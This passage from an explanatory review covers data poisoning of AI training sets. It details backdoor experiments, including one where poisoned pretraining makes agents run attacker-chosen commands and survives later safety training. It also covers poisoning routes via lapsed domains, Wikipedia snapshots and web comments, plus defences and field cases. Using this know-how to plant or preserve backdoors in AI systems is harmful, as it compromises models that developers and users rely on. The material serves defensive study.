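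Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with the German. Training then attributes the behaviour mainly to the task, because the task is a much larger part of each example. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out that explanation. In their model, the fraction L of the behaviour that appears in response to the trigger is

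$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{m}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_{\text{clean}}}}$$

Here q is the similarity between the clean and the poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 3% on their own, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. Adding clean data can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/m), which is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples but only 25% for 500, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. In the experiment, the model began to learn the behaviour at about 500 poisoned examples when it also had 100,000 clean ones.

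Clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones to strengthen the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the matching task with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell back to zero. A small image classifier showed the same pattern. It was trained on 500 marked digits with false labels and tested on marked digits of other classes. The backdoor worked on 10% of the test digits at first, and on 61% after the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the poisoned classes. Adding 9,000 clean images of other classes instead lowered the rate to 6%.

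More clean data eventually weakened the German backdoor again, once the poisoned share was so low that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. The language experiments covered only fine-tuning of small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs when training starts from scratch.

### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data had little effect on their attacks when mixed with the poison, but could remove a backdoor when used afterwards. The German backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in, though the researchers found no clear rule. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poison first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

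Training directed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With 100 examples of this, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%, and with 2,000 it fell close to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 250-document result therefore applies to models straight after their initial training, and the researchers don't claim that their backdoors would survive everything a developer does before release.

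Other backdoors do survive. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean training: imitating good answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This produced agents that execute commands on a computer, and the backdoor made them execute a command chosen by the attacker. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced that command.

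For the largest model and the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the other kind of trigger, the final rate was 10.5%. On the same amount of text and poison, the final rate for the more effective trigger rose with model size, from 13% for the smallest model to 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest.

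Hu and colleagues also lowered the amount of poison for the largest model and the less effective trigger, with one run at each level. The attack's success rate fell from 20% at a poisoned share of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The slight rise is probably noise. These runs can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents is the right measure, because they all used the same 100 billion tokens, so number and share fell together. But they show that 250 documents may be far too few for a more demanding behaviour that has to survive later training.

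The number of documents is also an ambiguous measure of the budget, because documents differ in length. A share of 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens is 500,000 tokens, so the 2,500 documents averaged only about 200 tokens each. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens. One attack therefore used ten times as many documents as the other but a similar amount of text. A budget stated as a number of examples needs a definition of one example.

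### Average quality depends on the mixture

All these experiments measured whether a particular behaviour appeared. An adversary may instead want to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

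$$\Delta\;\approx\;C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

For many simple models, the exponent a should be 2. A small share ε of poison moves the weights away from the best weights for clean data by a distance proportional to ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, it rises with the square of that distance, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. But the measured exponent was not a whole number, and it varied with the length of training and the size of the model.

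Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples cause the difference, and analyse a simplified regression problem in which such examples are common. A designer can limit the influence of extreme examples, but a strict limit discards real information and a loose one admits more poison. With the best limit for each ε, the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each quantity the model has to learn:

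- If each quantity has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can distort it badly. A lower share means that fewer quantities are hit, but those that are hit suffer as much as before. For one typical distribution of rare examples, the damage is proportional to √ε.
- If each quantity has plenty of clean examples, the poison is diluted everywhere. For the same distribution, the damage is proportional to ε.

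Reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 in the sparse case and 100 in the ample case. Simulations confirmed both rates for the simplified problem. Applying the theory to language models requires further assumptions, which future work would have to establish.

The power law is also weaker evidence for the share than the backdoor experiments are for the count. Each fit compares models trained on the same number of tokens, so the share of poison is proportional to the amount. A formula with m in place of ε would fit each comparison equally well, with a different constant C.

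### Why these results can agree

One explanation fits most of the findings, though it is an interpretation that none of these papers tests as a whole. What matters for a given input may be the share of poison among the training examples that resemble it. If a fraction p of n clean examples resemble the triggered inputs, that local share is

$$\frac{m}{m+pn}$$

The largest model's 260 billion training tokens correspond to about 155 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones. Suppose the trigger also occurs in one clean document in 10 million, or about 15 documents. The 250 poisoned documents are then 94% of the documents with the trigger (the local share), but 0.00016% of all the text (the overall share). Doubling the clean text halves the overall share but lowers the local share only to 89%. For poison that affects ordinary inputs, p is close to 1, so the local share nearly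 equals the overall share and also halves.

This would also explain why backdoors are so hard to detect from a model's average quality. If one input in 10 million contains the trigger, complete failure on those inputs raises the overall error rate by 0.00001 percentage points. In line with this, the largest poisoned models of Hu and colleagues scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The results of Pallakonda and colleagues also fit this explanation. The ratio of poisoned to clean data determined how the model behaved on inputs without the trigger, which the clean examples covered.

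The local share doesn't explain all the findings. Poisoning with 100 documents failed, although one would be enough for a trigger that never occurs in clean text if only the local share mattered. The effects of the learning rate and of densely packed batches suggest that training also needs enough updates to establish a new behaviour. The order of the data matters too, since clean training after the poison weakened backdoors even without examples that contained the trigger. A model uses the same weights for many inputs, so updates for ordinary text can also change its response to the trigger.

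The formula also doesn't predict that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Explaining that requires Clarke and colleagues' point that matching clean examples show which feature the behaviour belongs to. They also cite an apparent counterexample, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked across all requests. But according to Souly and colleagues, earlier studies of these later training stages didn't examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the 5% may reflect a minimum number of poisoned examples.

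### What a defence has to count

A guarantee based on the share can be correct and still not rule out a backdoor. Under Huber contamination with ε = 0.00016%, the median is off by at most about two millionths of a standard deviation, which would be negligible for a network of sensors. The same share was enough to control a language model's response to a trigger. More generally, a guarantee that the average error is at most 0.1% still holds if a model fails on every input of a kind that makes up less than 0.1% of normal use.

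If an adversary plants 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 99% of them still lets 250 through, however much clean text surrounds them. Testing a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone is also unreliable, because the 5,000 poisoned examples used by Clarke and colleagues looked harmless until they were mixed with clean data.

A partition ensemble trains separate models on separate parts of the data and has them vote. Its advantage here is that its certificate is already stated as a number of examples. To certify a unanimous answer against 250 added documents, the ensemble needs at least 501 parts, because a vote among 500 could end in a tie. If a tenth of the models vote for the adversary's answer even without an attack, it needs more than 625 parts.

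Certificates of this size exist for small image datasets. The 392 changed labels in the earlier CIFAR-10 example are 0.8% of the training set, about 5,000 times the share of the 250 documents. But the number of parts depends on the number of poisoned examples, so the tiny share doesn't make the certificate easier to obtain for a language model. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 501 parts leaves about 519 million for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original. Certifying against 1,000 poisoned documents would require at least 2,001 parts.

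The certificate requires 501 parts because it assumes that one poisoned document can control a model, whereas 100 weren't enough in the experiments. If every attack needed more than 100 documents per model, 250 could control at most two models, and five parts with 52 billion tokens each would be enough. But the only evidence for this assumption is that one attack failed with 100 documents. An attack that needed fewer documents could defeat an ensemble of five, while the certificate for 501 parts would remain valid.

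## Field evidence: the budgets of real attackers

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments worked because the researchers put them directly into the training text. A real attacker has to get its documents into that text from outside, so its budget depends on what it can reach and what it can afford.

### What an outsider could reach

Publishers of image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Website owners sometimes let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys one decides which pictures later users receive from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could control this way. In 2023, 60 dollars a year could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images.

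When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of that dataset, a model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. An attacker can't change the captions, so they have to buy lapsed domains that hosted images with suitable captions. The researchers assumed a budget of $1,000 for these purchases.

Wikipedia is open to a different attack, because developers train on snapshots that it takes on a published schedule. Someone who edits an article just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across other languages. They made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

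They also checked two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain, but its new owner was serving adverts, and they saw no sign of a real attack.

The prices are now out of date, and some of the gaps have closed. Six datasets have added a hash for each image, which lets the downloader reject any file that has changed. But strict checking also rejects many images with harmless changes. In a dataset that began with 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, largely because websites resize and re-encode pictures. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

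A newer route requires no purchase at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much an attacker could place through public comment sections. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the training text for language models, and simulated the later steps:

1. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages.
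2. Of the comments they inserted there, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
3. Of those, 5.5% survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, but only about 6,300 of them would have comments. Automated posting could do this. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and so faced no moderators. Their sample also contained only pages that the crawler had visited. Their comments averaged under 40 words, so matching the text in the 250 documents would take more than thirty times as many comments.

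Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text in which a tiny share was comments favouring one company over a rival. The models came to prefer the favoured company. After later training on clean instructions, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in one with 709 million.

### Intent, presence and effect

These studies show what an attacker could do. Few reported cases of actual language model poisoning have all the evidence needed: that someone meant to poison the model, that the material reached the training data, and that it changed the model's behaviour.

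The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of over 190 pro-Russian websites that, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its intent is inferred. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The American Sunlight Project itself writes of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

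There is firmer evidence that the network's pages are in Common Crawl. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found about 40,000 of its English pages there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). One monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in the same crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. They would still outnumber the 250 documents by 160 to 1, but those documents were all used to train one behaviour, while the Pravda articles cover many subjects.

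DFRLab's evidence for the Pravda network shows only that its pages are in the Common Crawl archive, though DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The large open model it tested, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. DFRLab's tests on older material show why being in the archive isn't enough to establish that a model learned the text. The model completed almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, but DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Many pages of a pro-Chinese network were archived without their text, because the crawler doesn't run the scripts that load it.

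Researchers have measured the effect on chatbots directly, with conflicting results. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that study's choice of questions and describes a test of four chatbots the following month. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. This fits the earlier idea of a local share, since a few false pages can be most of what exists on an obscure subject. Because these chatbots can search the web while answering, neither study shows what the models had learned in training.

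The evidence of presence and effect is stronger for state media, but intent to influence models is hard to establish because governments also publish for human readers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models are more favourable to governments when prompted in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That finding is only a correlation, but they also trained models further on Chinese state-coordinated text, and those models became more favourable to the Chinese government.

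The share of text that governments control varies widely between languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state-media pages in FineWeb, a large public collection of training text. They made up 0.19% of the English text from 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur and 7.8% of the Belarusian text. Without editorially independent broadcasters, the Uyghur and Belarusian figures fall to about 10% and 5%. More than one government may contribute to each figure, so these are upper limits on what a single adversary controls.

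Li and colleagues also found that an adversary's share can grow without the adversary doing anything. Among English state-media pages, the proportion from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the most recent increase happened because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers.

The intent is sometimes explicit in tools built by opponents of AI. Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to crawlers. Other tools, called tarpits, trap crawlers in endless generated pages to waste their time. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl for the first half of 2026, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain. They found one tarpit page in a part of FineWeb with over 443 million documents.

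Filtering might not keep the rest out. A public filter for training code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code, although two thirds of the samples checked by hand contained errors. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on this material, so its effect is unknown. The total of 564 pages exceeds 250, but most of them are incoherent text with no common trigger, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether they could plant a backdoor.

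### What practitioners report

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders could access, and the answers are more useful for setting a budget than opinions about attackers. The table compares the share of training data that attackers alter in published research with the share that practitioners take from public sources.

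| Share of training data | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |
| Below 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Above 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

About a fifth of the practitioners didn't answer. The last two figures are upper limits because the survey used different ranges. Most research assumes that the attacker alters 10–30% of the data, which is the least common range in practice; companies tend to use either a lot of public data or none. Even when a company uses a lot of public data, an attacker is unlikely to control all of it.

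An outsider can tamper with training data without reaching the finished dataset, so asking only about access to that dataset is misleading. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no such access, but about one in six of these respondents took more than half of their data from public sources, where an outsider could alter it before the company collected it. Almost half of all respondents also fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, so part of their exposure comes from data they have never seen.

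Attackers who probe a trained model have a query budget, the number of inputs they can try. Here, too, research concentrates on an unusual case. Many attacks that see only the model's outputs need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. Most of those who answered allowed none, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

### False satellite signals

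Attacks on satellite navigation are frequent, but the counts differ widely. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an aviation group, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day, up from 300 a day in the first half of that year. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* cites a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) figure of 6,000 spoofing events for all of 2024.

Under-reporting probably explains much of the gap. Slides from an International Civil Aviation Organization workshop (ICAO, 2026) put pilot reports at 2.6% to 8.1% of detected interference events from December 2025 to May 2026. A designer who relied on pilot reports would underestimate the frequency of interference by a factor of 12 to 38. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) quotes an estimate that the true number of spoofing events is 50 times the reported number.

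Many counts also mix spoofing with jamming, which drowns out the signal instead of imitating it. RTÉ reports more than 430,000 incidents of the two kinds combined in 2024. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) estimated 59 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). IATA (2026) later warned that airlines might report more losses from 2025. The difference between spoofing and jamming matters for a sensor budget because a sensor known to be missing lowers p−2q by one, while a false one lowers it by two.

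An average over all flights is a poor estimate of the interference rate on any particular route. EASA (2026) says interference occurs regularly, especially at the edge of conflict zones. RNT Foundation quotes long-haul operators who report it on almost 100% of flights from Europe to Asia-Pacific and the Middle East. An airline on those routes should plan for an attack on every flight.

None of these counts includes the size of the false offset, so we can't derive an attack radius from them. An attack's duration is also hard to state because its effects can outlast the false signal. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup doubts that crews can rely on GPS at any point after spoofing, and the ICAO slides discuss lasting effects on 397 transatlantic flights that attackers had first spoofed over the Black Sea.

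The records show that one attack can reach many systems. According to Aviation Week, a false signal overpowers the weak satellite signals, and the receiver then passes a false position, time and altitude to many other aircraft systems. This conflicts with models in which the adversary has to falsify sensors one at a time and controls only a minority of them.

If three of the wagon's five position sensors are satellite receivers, one transmitter can give all three the same false position and outvote the other two. If the designer gives the three receivers a single shared vote, the other two sensors win by two votes to one. The relevant number is how many sources an adversary would have to attack separately, which may be much smaller than the number of instruments. Receivers that use several satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo, count as separate sources only if the adversary can't imitate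 all of those systems at once.

### From access to an assumed budget

Taking the largest attack on record as the budget would be risky. A team that counted the Pravda network's English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 would have found 37 and, doubling that for safety, planned for 74. A year later, the true figure was about 540 times higher. Attackers also respond to defences. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of its generator between February and June 2026, and EASA (2026) reports that jamming and spoofing are becoming more sophisticated. The search for lapsed-domain attacks also could not have found an attacker who used a different method.

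The attacker's access is a sounder starting point for estimating the budget, because a team can measure it before any attack. If 4% of the training data comes from sources that strangers can edit or buy, and the team has verified the rest, the contamination share can't exceed 4%. That limits the error of a median, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, whose success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

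To limit how many documents an attacker can contribute, the team can cap the number it accepts from each source. With at most ten documents per website, a network of 190 sites could contribute no more than 1,900. The attacker can open more sites, but each one takes money or effort, so the team can ask how many independent sites an adversary could plausibly run. The cap works only if the team can tell which pages a site's owner controls, because comments that an attacker leaves on thousands of other people's websites would get past it.

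A team can also reduce how much data an attacker can reach. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia held back new edits for a day before including them in a snapshot, instead of for five minutes, its editors would have time to reverse 90% of malicious edits rather than 50%. *TildeOpen LLM* reports applying extra filtering to Russian-language text because much of it comes from a country that suppresses other views.

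A measurement of how much of a dataset an attacker could control soon goes out of date. When the image dataset COYO-700M was released in August 2022, 0.1% of its images, about 750,000, were already on lapsed domains that anyone could have bought for less than 1,000 dollars. Some domains had expired during the nearly one year its publishers took to collect the list. A team that bases its assumed budget on access therefore has to repeat the check whenever it downloads the data again.
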